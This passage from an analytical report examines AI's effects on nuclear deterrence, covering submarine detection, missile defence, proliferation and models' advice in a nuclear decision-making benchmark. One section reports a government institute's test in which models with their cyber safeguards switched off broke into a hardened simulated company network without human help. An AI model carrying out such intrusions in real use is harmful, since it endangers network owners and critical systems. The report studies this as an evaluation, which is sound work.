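Submarines are harder to find than trucks because a searcher has to rely mainly on sound. Passive sonar detects sound from a submarine's machinery and propeller, and AI can learn to recognize faint patterns in the noise. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose missile submarines and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to these submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

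In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez dismisses the other technologies. He argues that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that currently limit detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. He based his judgement of AI on unclassified research, so a secret programme might be more advanced, though it would face the same ocean conditions.

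A rough calculation shows why a modest improvement would not be enough. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. If a sensor can detect a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, covering 20 million square kilometres would take at least 250,000 sensors. If AI doubled the range, it would still take more than 60,000, each needing power and a way to transmit data.

Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better processing can't fully make up for quieter submarines. A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms, and an opponent can add noise and decoys. Nuclear-powered submarines already have such trouble detecting one another that they occasionally collide. Navies now rely more on active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, but the pulses can reveal the searcher. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable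 retaliatory forces for at least 20 years.

Narrow waters are the best place to search for submarines. Horowitz describes how sensors between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom could detect submarines passing through. But a day later, a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of 180,000 square kilometres. Underwater drones could try to follow it, but they would have to be quiet, carry enough power for weeks and communicate through water, which blocks most radio signals. Better algorithms would not remove these limits, though Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI, batteries and communications all advanced faster than experts assume.

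Others expect much faster change. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that hiding missile submarines might become impossible. The UK Defence Journal suggested in 2025 that by the 2030s, ships, aircraft and drones working together may make the oceans as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the prospects for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. For that to happen, AI would have to speed up much more than data processing.

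China is building the most ambitious known undersea sensor network. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes five layers of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) said that China could build extensive seabed sensors inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Such a network could endanger American attack submarines near China, but it would be much less useful against American missile submarines, which can stay in the open ocean.

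On the public evidence, Sanchez and Stefanick have the stronger case for the next decade or two. They examine the physical limits one by one, whereas the forecasts of transparency depend on many sensors working together at a scale nobody has demonstrated.

### Attacks on command networks

An attacker could also prevent retaliation by stopping the launch order from reaching the crews. AI has recently become much better at breaking into computer networks. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete the British government AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built to be hard to attack (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The models had no human help, and the network's designers had not deliberately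 left a way in.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports these figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and adds that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Twelve successes out of twelve are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, which would still be remarkable for $168.

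The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In separate tests on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 39 per cent of hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed in any of the most difficult challenges.

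No public test covers nuclear systems. Compared with the networks tested, a nuclear command network probably has more specialised equipment, tighter access and people on watch. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours in testing, whereas an intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes, so an attacker would have to break in beforehand and stay hidden until the strike. A test in which nobody monitors the network can't show whether a model could do that.

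The attacker would also have to block every route an order could take. If there were five independent routes and the attack had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five would be 59 per cent. As with the launchers, a weakness shared by all the routes would raise that figure. The results from Zero Energy show that ordinary hardened networks are less safe than their owners believed, but they don't show that a state could count on blocking orders to a rival's nuclear forces.

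A cyberattack could start a nuclear war even if it doesn't disable any retaliatory forces. SIPRI researchers give the example of AI-assisted hacking of a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may only want an advantage in a conventional war, but the victim may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Spying carries a similar risk, because an officer who finds an intruder in a command network can't easily tell whether the intruder wants to read messages or block them.

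More states and groups may soon be able to cause such incidents. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were closer to the best models than in 2025, when it measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses in their own networks. They have some advantages, since they know the design and can repeat the test after each repair. At $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000. But engineers have to test repairs to nuclear systems slowly, because a faulty one could cause a false alarm or block a genuine order. AI that defends a network automatically calls for the same caution, because software that blocks suspicious messages during an attack might also block messages from the president.

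### Why fear of exposure can be enough

A state can act as if it has lost its second-strike capability even when it hasn't. Its rival will keep any tracking system secret, so the state can't check how well the system works. It may prepare for the worst, and each way of doing so has drawbacks.

| Response | How it protects the force | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out launchers and submarines earlier | They are harder to hit away from base | The rival sees preparations for an attack |
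| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before warheads land | A false alarm leads to war |
| Giving local commanders authority to launch | They can retaliate if the leader is dead | A mistaken or unauthorised launch |
| Building more weapons | More of them survive | The rival fears a first strike and builds more too |

Horowitz links launch on warning and delegated authority to both tracking and the speed of conventional war. If AI lets an enemy advance very quickly, leaders may fear losing the war, or their own lives, before they can decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), describe automated retaliation as another response to this fear. They quote two American writers who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based system of this kind to keep its deterrent credible.

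These changes can raise the risk of nuclear war even if the tracking system doesn't work. If fear of exposure made a leader ten times more likely to launch on a credible false alarm, the risk from false alarms would rise tenfold. The rival may also overrate its AI surveillance during the early hype that Horowitz expects, and take more chances in a crisis.

Building more weapons is the least hurried response, but it can take a very large number. A state with 100 launchers can expect five to survive if the attacker destroys 95 per cent. If better tracking raises that to 99 per cent, the state needs 500 launchers to expect the same five survivors. Lieber and Press consider arms racing almost inevitable, and conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be destabilising because they leave an attacker fewer targets. This conclusion follows only if the means of finding weapons are improving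 faster than the means of hiding them, which their critics dispute.

Conventional operations can cause the same fear by accident. China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home in waters called bastions, where ships, aircraft and other submarines protect them. Stefanick notes that an American campaign against Chinese attack submarines could also threaten missile submarines in the same waters. If AI made that campaign more effective, China might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it. The United States could limit such operations, but would lose some of its advantage in the conventional war.

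### How AI could protect retaliatory forces

Stefanick argues that the technologies that might expose submarines will do more to protect them. China can install and repair sensors in the South China Sea far more easily than the United States can, and use them to detect American submarines that try to follow its own. Better processing of sensor data can also help a submarine's captain detect something nearby in time to evade it. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send, down from 96 in 1985 to about 50 in 2022.

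On land, AI could plan routes that hide launchers from passing satellites, vary their movements so that software can't predict them, and place decoys where a searcher would expect real launchers. It could also redirect messages when part of a command network fails, so that a leader could wait out an attack and still give an order afterwards. These uses, like many of the threats, remain mostly theoretical because no state publishes how well it can hide its forces.

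Horowitz suggests that uncrewed submarines or aircraft could strengthen the deterrent of a state with few weapons because they could stay on patrol for months, though most governments would probably not trust a nuclear weapon to a vehicle with no crew.

According to Andrew Erickson (2026), a resilient force of missile submarines may make Beijing more confident that it can manage American intervention in a regional war. Such a force would give China less reason to fire early out of fear, but perhaps also less reason to avoid the war.

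AI is more likely to expose small arsenals than large ones. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has almost no chance of destroying all of 100 launchers, but a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of 10. Lieber and Press expect technology to widen this gap between strong and weak nuclear powers. Horowitz names North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, as states that might feel vulnerable enough to be tempted by automation. AI could therefore leave deterrence between the United States and Russia largely unchanged but make a confrontation with North Korea considerably more dangerous.

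## Whether AI-improved missile defense steadies or unsettles deterrence

An attacker that failed to find every launcher might still hope to shoot down the missiles fired back. AI could make that hope more realistic by improving missile defense, which could tempt a government to start a nuclear war. Better defense could also prevent a war by helping a country stop a single missile launched by mistake.

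### Three chances to hit a missile

A defender has three chances to hit an intercontinental missile, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The first is the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes. The burning rocket motor makes the missile bright, and its warheads and decoys are still attached. But an interceptor launched from land, sea or air would usually have to start within about 500 kilometres of the intercept point, so only interceptors in orbit could reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China in time.

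In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, it falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute, so a defender can protect only a small area, such as a city or a command post.

The midcourse phase allows the most time for interception but poses the hardest problem, which is telling warheads from decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one, or break up the last rocket stage so that the pieces look like warheads on radar. The interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a small guided craft that destroys its target by colliding with it. The kill vehicle's sensors first detect the objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and can make out shapes only in the last few seconds.

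The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) counts 44 American interceptors in Alaska and California for stopping intercontinental missiles. The system hit its target in 11 of the 20 tests that the American Physical Society counted from 1999 onwards. The tests were easier than a real attack. Every successful test was timed so that the sun lit the target against a dark background, and when testers included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. The Pentagon's testing office concludes that the system can stop a small number of missiles with simple decoys. The society expects it to remain unreliable against more difficult attacks for the next 15 years.

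### What AI could improve

AI could help most with telling warheads from decoys. A learned classifier could combine radar and infrared readings from the whole flight and pick up small differences in how objects wobble or cool. This could save many interceptors, because operators would fire four or five at each object they couldn't rule out. If ten missiles each released one warhead and four convincing decoys, the operators would need at least 200 interceptors. With software that identified every decoy, they would need 40, slightly fewer than the United States has. Even with that software, an attack with twelve missiles would require more interceptors than the country has.

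Such a classifier would be harder to train than a missile-warning filter. An opponent designs its decoys to fool the classifier and has no reason to show them in advance, so the training data would come largely from simulations. The Pentagon's testing office found that its missile-defence simulations fall short of realistic threats in their decoys, debris and numbers of missiles. An opponent could also explode a warhead high above the atmosphere, which would disturb the radar and infrared data the classifier needs.

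The classifier's mistakes would affect several interceptors at once. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success and they fail independently, four of them have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. But if the software has chosen the wrong balloon, all four will miss.

AI could also track many objects at once and assign interceptors to them. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America*, which argues for a larger shield, says such tools will free operators from calculation to concentrate on judgement. That is plausible in the midcourse phase, when operators have minutes, but in the boost phase they would have almost no time to judge anything.

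### What the United States plans to build

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, to defend against attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first priority, defending against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). Decapitation means a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to complete the first stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, and a second stage with newer technology by 2035.

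The Space Force is developing the most controversial part, interceptors in low Earth orbit. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* announces 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, and a demonstration in 2028. It states that the whole defence "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to cope with faster missiles, but doesn't specify what the AI would do. The contractors passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein told Congress in April that the Pentagon would not produce these boost-phase interceptors unless they were "affordable and scalable", according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility of Space-Based Interceptors*.

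In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit separately asked companies for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles and fit on a satellite or a ground-based interceptor. It wanted laboratory tests within nine months and a demonstration in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. The unit would consider methods including infrared, radio and laser ranging, according to Perez, a reporter for the technology outlet MeriTalk. Such hardware may matter more than the algorithm, since software can use only the differences between decoys and missiles that the sensors record.

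### What thirty seconds of human judgement would cost

Satellites in low orbit can't stay above a launch site, so a defender needs many of them to always have one within reach. The American Physical Society calculated how many it would take to defend most of the continental United States against North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 missiles. The Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the Hwasong-15.

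| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Giving someone half a minute to decide whether to fire at ten Hwasong-18s would require 20,000 more satellites. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the US Congressional Budget Office estimates an average cost of $22 million per satellite. At that price, the additional satellites would cost $440 billion, and they would need replacing about every five years. The total is rough, because the satellite count and the price come from studies that assume different designs, but it shows how strong the financial case for automatic firing would be. The US promise of human control over nuclear weapons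 would not rule out automatic firing, because these interceptors would not be nuclear.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) warn in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a system that fires automatically 15 seconds after a launch would leave no real time for a decision. It might attack peaceful space launches or research rockets like the Norwegian one that alarmed Russia in 1995. An opponent could also launch cheap, unarmed rockets to make the system waste its interceptors. Many interceptions of North Korean missiles would take place over China, and kill vehicles that missed would come down in China or Russia. Either country might mistake a volley of interceptors fired in error for the start of an attack.

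AI would do little to reduce the basic cost of missile defense. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a shield of the kind Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 space-based interceptors, enough to engage ten missiles at a time. In the American Physical Society's estimates, the number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles. If the same holds here, a salvo of 100 would require about 78,000. Cheaper rockets would not help much either, since launches account for less than 5 per cent of the cost of this layer. Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years and maintains that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of the design.

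### The same shield against a first strike and against retaliation

Suppose a country has 1,500 warheads and its rival has a shield that stops 90 per cent of any attack. If the country fires everything, 150 warheads get through and destroy the rival. But if the rival strikes first and leaves the country only 100 warheads, 10 get through when it retaliates. The shield therefore protects the rival better against retaliation than against a first strike, even though it stops the same share of warheads in both cases.

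A real shield has a fixed number of interceptors, which widens the gap between how well it handles a full attack and how well it handles retaliation by the warheads that survive a first strike. With 200 interceptors that each have a 90 per cent chance of success, the defender can engage only 200 of 1,500 warheads. If only 100 warheads survive, it can fire at each one twice.

| Shield | Get through in a full attack by 1,500 warheads | Get through in retaliation by 100 |
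|---|---|---|
| Stops 90% of any attack | 150 | 10 |
| Stops 99% of any attack | 15 | 1 |
| 200 interceptors, each with a 90% chance | 1,320 | 1 |

These interception rates are generous. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, Israeli and American defences stopped an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the ballistic missiles that reached them, and those were much slower than intercontinental missiles. Ten warheads would be a catastrophe, since even one could kill a million people in a large city. But a leader who expected to be attacked anyway might prefer 10 warheads to 150, and the rival, knowing this, would have more reason to fire before it lost its weapons.

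### The case for a shield

Missile defences can help most when only a few missiles are coming. Since 1999, US policy has been to prepare for a small attack by a country such as North Korea, or for an accidental or unauthorised launch by Russia or China. With defences, a president who saw one missile approaching could try to shoot it down and find out who had fired it and why, instead of having only the choice to accept the strike or retaliate. This would be especially useful if a third party had launched the missile to provoke a war between two others.

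Missile defense could also reduce the pressure to launch on warning. In 1983, Petrov's computer showed five incoming missiles. A government that could probably stop five missiles would have less reason to act on such a warning, and waiting would reveal the error. Missile defense would not help in this way with a warning of 2,200 missiles, like the one in 1979, because an attack that size would overwhelm any system now planned. For large attacks, defending leaders and their command posts would help more. Leaders who were likely to survive could wait, and such a defense would do little to protect cities from retaliation. The first stage of Golden Dome might work this way if it concentrates on stopping decapitation strikes.

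CSIS adds that even an imperfect missile defense would force an enemy to plan a larger attack, a graver decision than firing a few missiles as a threat. The defense would also give American leaders ways to respond without nuclear weapons. The argument is reasonable for attacks meant to coerce, but an enemy that had already decided on war might fire more missiles.

### How Russia and China have responded

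Critics of missile defence expect rivals to build whatever weapons they need to penetrate it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 to prevent this kind of arms race, and it limited both countries' defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that US missile defence should stop.

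President Putin has since announced several weapons designed to defeat American defences. They include the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, the Poseidon underwater drone, and Sarmat, a large missile that can carry many warheads and decoys. Putin has suggested that Sarmat could reach the United States over the South Pole, where American radars and interceptors are sparse. Sarmat had its second successful test in May 2026, according to Stein and colleagues.

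China's responses are harder to interpret. It tested a gliding weapon in orbit in 2021 and has built hundreds of missile silos. The US Defense Department reports that China's military says it needs decoys, multiple warheads and gliding weapons to counter missile defences. Stein and colleagues also cite Chinese diplomats and military specialists who reportedly said they would copy the Soviet plan for defeating Reagan-era defences in space. That plan combined more missiles and warheads with weapons to destroy the shield. Most of this evidence about motives is second-hand, and governments have an interest in blaming a rival for their own build-up. The silos would also help China survive a first strike even if the United States had no shield.

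Supporters of defences read the same history differently. Trachtenberg (2025) points out in *Defending America* that the Obama administration continued to avoid defences against Russia and China, partly because it believed both would become more cooperative. Both expanded or modernised their forces anyway. Peters (2025), in *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, treats that growth as a reason to defend against them. But missile designers have to plan about 20 years ahead, as the American Physical Society notes, so China may have been preparing for defences it expected, and the timing fits both accounts. By the Society's reasoning, a defence gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but rivals start to react as soon as a government begins work on it.

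The effect on deterrence also depends on how rivals respond. Extra decoys and faster-burning missiles waste money but don't add much pressure to fire first. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate that a missile only 5 per cent heavier could cut its burn time to 100 seconds, which would cancel much of what a defender gained from faster software. Attacks on satellites are more dangerous. Russia has deployed lasers that can dazzle them, and US officials say it is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. If Russia blinded satellites to get past interceptors, it might also blind the ones that would show that no attack was under way.

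### When each side is right

The answer depends first on how many warheads the other country could still fire after a first strike, compared with the number of interceptors. AI may help interceptors miss less often, but a single kill vehicle can't destroy more than one warhead. The table assumes that every interceptor carries one kill vehicle and never misses. The larger number comes from the CBO's design, which has 180 interceptors at three sites and 192 at four others, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

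| Warheads fired in retaliation | Get through 44 perfect interceptors | Get through 372 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 6 | 0 |
| 500 | 456 | 128 |

Even if today's US missile defense system worked perfectly, Russia could still deter the United States as long as hundreds of Russian warheads survived a US first strike. In Russia's case, then, supporters are right that a small system can guard against accidental launches at little risk. Russia would have to worry only if the United States built many more interceptors or became much better at destroying Russian weapons before launch.

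The critics' case is strongest for China. The American Physical Society judged that the planned American interceptors, including those on ships, would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive a first strike. China's new silos may change that, which is probably one reason to build them. Interceptors in orbit would not reassure Beijing even if they were aimed only at North Korea, because they would also pass over China's new silo fields. The northernmost of these, at Hami, is at nearly the same latitude as North Korea's northern edge.

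A shield that could stop ten North Korean missiles would protect Americans from an accident or an attack, but it would also threaten North Korea's ability to retaliate. According to the American Physical Society, one reason people might value a limited defence is that it would make a preventive war easier. North Korean leaders who feared such a war would want more missiles and might fire them sooner. The United States would then be better protected against any given attack, but an attack would be more likely.

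Agreed limits on interceptors would help because a rival can't observe how good the defense's software is. It can count interceptor silos by satellite, but it couldn't see an update that doubled the success rate of decoy recognition. Suppose China wants 50 warheads to get through. If it believes the defense stops 90 per cent of any attack, it needs 500 surviving warheads. If it fears that AI has raised the figure to 99 per cent, it needs 5,000. With a verified limit of 372 kill vehicles, 422 would be enough however good the AI became, since each kill vehicle can destroy at most one warhead. The limit would have to cover interceptors on ships and satellites, and inspectors would have to count kill vehicles, since the next American interceptor will carry several.

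The choice of weapon could also limit which countries' missiles a defense threatens. The American Physical Society describes proposals for interceptors on drones off the North Korean coast. These interceptors could be too far from Russian and Chinese missiles to threaten them. They might intercept a Hwasong-15, but they would be too slow to stop a Hwasong-18 launched from many of its possible sites.

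## Whether AI will mean more or fewer nuclear-armed states

AI that tracks missiles or guides interceptors mainly affects the nine states that already have nuclear weapons. AI could also change the number of nuclear-armed states, either by making a bomb easier to build (supply) or by changing how much governments want one (demand). For some states, the technical barrier is already weak. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that fully understand how to produce nuclear material but have not built weapons.

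### What AI could make easier

A weapons programme needs expertise and fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that powers the explosion. Allison and Herzog expect AI to help most with expertise, especially the practical knowledge that engineers usually learn from one another rather than from manuals. Companies train their models to be good at science because customers pay for it, so the models may become more useful to a weapons programme without anyone intending it. Other researchers are more optimistic because states have often struggled to absorb complicated new technology into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states already have people who can use it.

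Fissile material is harder to obtain than a weapon design, because producing it takes large plants, specialised equipment and time. In an invented example, a state needs three years to design a weapon and eight to produce the material, and does both at once. AI that halved the design time would not give the state its first bomb any sooner. AI would matter more if it helped the state build and run the plants, or make parts that export controls now stop it from importing. Allison and Herzog think AI might do both, but they assume that material limits would remain even with extremely capable design software.

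They also modelled the chance that at least one secret weapons programme would escape detection over ten years. They assumed a 5 per cent chance each year that some state starts one. In one version this rate stays constant, and in the other it can rise up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead of detection.

| How fast AI and related technologies improve | Rate of attempts stays constant | More states try as detection falls behind |
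|---|---|---|
| Double about every 3 years | 16% | 16% |
| Double about every 2 years | 23% | 30% |
| Double every 7 months | 33% | 76% |

Most of the rise to 76 per cent comes from the assumed fourfold increase. The model is therefore better evidence that governments' willingness to try matters than it is of how many would try. An undetected programme may also fail to produce a bomb.

### What one developer has done

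The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, spent a year testing the AI company Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency and Anthropic then built a classifier that flags worrying conversations. In a test on invented prompts, it caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

There were just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent implies that only about 80 were harmless, so the true rate of false flags could be almost 4 per cent. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

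This safeguard could stop an individual or a smuggling network that relies on Claude, but it would do little against a government, which has its own scientists and could run an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic's announcement gives no measure of how much its models could help a weapons programme, so we can infer little from the classifier's results about the size of the danger.

### Why a government might want a bomb more, or less

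A government that can't match a rival's AI-enabled conventional forces may want nuclear weapons to compensate. A government that can afford such forces may instead decide it doesn't need nuclear weapons, because drones and accurate missiles already let it threaten what its rival values.

AI could also make a secret nuclear programme more likely to be found and attacked. This would deter a state that is just starting far more than one that is nearly done, which might hurry instead. If a programme had a 30 per cent chance each year of being discovered and destroyed, a state that needed five years would have a 17 per cent chance of finishing, while one that needed six months would have an 84 per cent chance. If AI raised the yearly risk to 50 per cent, those chances would fall to 3 and 71 per cent.

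### Iran after the bombing

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception may be a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

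The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can't establish how much of this uranium Iran has now or where it is. At a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

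The bombing set back Iran's ability to build a weapon but may have given it more reason to want one. Hassan Ghashghavi, a senior member of parliament, called leaving the NPT a serious national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). He has also said a future religious ruling on nuclear weapons could differ from the ban issued by the late Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. According to The Levant Files' *Iran's Nuclear Red Line Under Pressure* (2026), such remarks are not a formal change of policy. Press TV is a state broadcaster, and Iranian officials may be using the threat of withdrawal to bargain.

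AI is not part of these arguments. Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) bases the case for leaving on the attacks and on lost trust in international safeguards. AI may have contributed indirectly, since it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day in 2026. But the United States and Israel could have bombed Iran's nuclear sites without AI, and Iranians would probably still be having much the same debate.

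### South Korea, Japan, Poland and Saudi Arabia

In August 2026 Gallup Korea found that 65 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons and 30 per cent did not. Support reached 60 per cent even among voters of the governing Democratic Party (Kim 2026, *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*). President Trump had just ordered a sharp cut in the annual US–South Korean military exercise (Zhan 2026, *韓國民調： 65%支持擁核、近半認同李在明收回「這個」*). Experts quoted in *Anketa* (2026), a Serbian summary of Japanese coverage, saw growing doubts about whether the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend South Korea.

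The same poll is evidence against the idea that strong conventional forces can replace a bomb. Seventy per cent of respondents thought South Korea's military was stronger than North Korea's, yet most wanted nuclear weapons. They may have been comparing only conventional forces, which can't offset a nuclear arsenal. The government has been more cautious than the public. It is pursuing nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons, according to Yonhap's *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026). In an American survey described in the article, 58 per cent supported the submarines, but 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb. If South Korea built a bomb to make up for weak American support, it could lose more of that support.

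Japan has pledged since 1967 not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. But *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies which suggests that support for nuclear weapons in Japan or South Korea could rise rapidly if the other country built them first. If each country had a 2 per cent chance of building a bomb this decade for its own reasons, and the decisions were independent, the chance that both would do so would be 0.04 per cent. If one country's bomb instead gave the other a 50 per cent chance of following, the chance of both building one would be about 2 per cent, or fifty times as high.

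Poland is concerned about Russia. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that the country should consider options involving nuclear weapons, and discussed protection by France's arsenal. President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station some of its nuclear weapons in Poland, which would put them on new territory. Neither arrangement would create a new nuclear-armed state. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would develop a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

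AI does not feature prominently in any of these four debates. People in South Korea and Poland worry mainly about a nuclear-armed neighbour and an unreliable ally, and the Saudi statement was about Iran. AI could still affect such debates by making allies feel safer or less safe. South Koreans might be less inclined to want a bomb if American forces could defend them more effectively with AI, and more inclined if North Korean cyberattacks or drones improved faster.

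### What AI models advise

Governments might also ask AI whether to build a nuclear bomb. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark by Jensen and colleagues includes 25 scenarios in which a state without nuclear weapons faces this choice. All eight models advised against building one in at least 99 per cent of responses, and Claude, ERNIE and Gemini did so every time. The models recommended building one in about 5 per cent of responses for Iran, 1 per cent for South Korea and 0.2 per cent for Japan, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

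The models had only two options to choose from. Every prompt also included an official's opinion, such as a warning that a bomb would violate the NPT, so we can't tell how much these opinions influenced the answers. The researchers reran a few prompts from these scenarios and from a set about other states' programmes, adding "none of the above" as a third option. The models chose it in 14 of 48 responses.

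The results also don't predict what states will do. A model may advise against a bomb because it learned from text that mostly treats proliferation as wrong, or because its developers trained it to be cautious. The models almost never recommended a bomb to South Korea, although South Koreans favoured one by two to one in the Gallup poll. A government that had already decided to build a weapon would be more likely to ask a model how to build it than whether it should.

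Another 25 scenarios in the benchmark are about stopping another country's nuclear programme. Every model chose a middle course in most of its responses, from 51 per cent for Claude to 67 per cent for GPT. In the example that Jensen and colleagues print, the middle course is covert sabotage. That example appears to swap the labels of the two extremes, so that a military attack counts as "no intervention". If the data contain the same mistake, the reported rates for the extremes are unreliable, but the preference for a middle course would not be affected. A middle course isn't necessarily safe advice, because sabotage might delay a programme but might also convince the other government that it needs a bomb.

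### From more states to more risk

The number of pairs of nuclear-armed states grows faster than the number of states. With n states there are n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so nine states form 36 pairs and twelve form 66. But most pairs, such as Britain and France or Israel and India, are unlikely to fight. Perhaps seven of today's 36 pairs are hostile enough for a war to be plausible: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China.

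The effect of a tenth nuclear-armed state therefore depends on which state it is. The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| New nuclear-armed state | New pairs | Nuclear-armed states it might plausibly fight |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 9 | United States, Israel |
| South Korea | 9 | North Korea, China |
| Japan | 9 | China, North Korea, Russia |
| Poland | 9 | Russia |
| Brazil | 9 | None |

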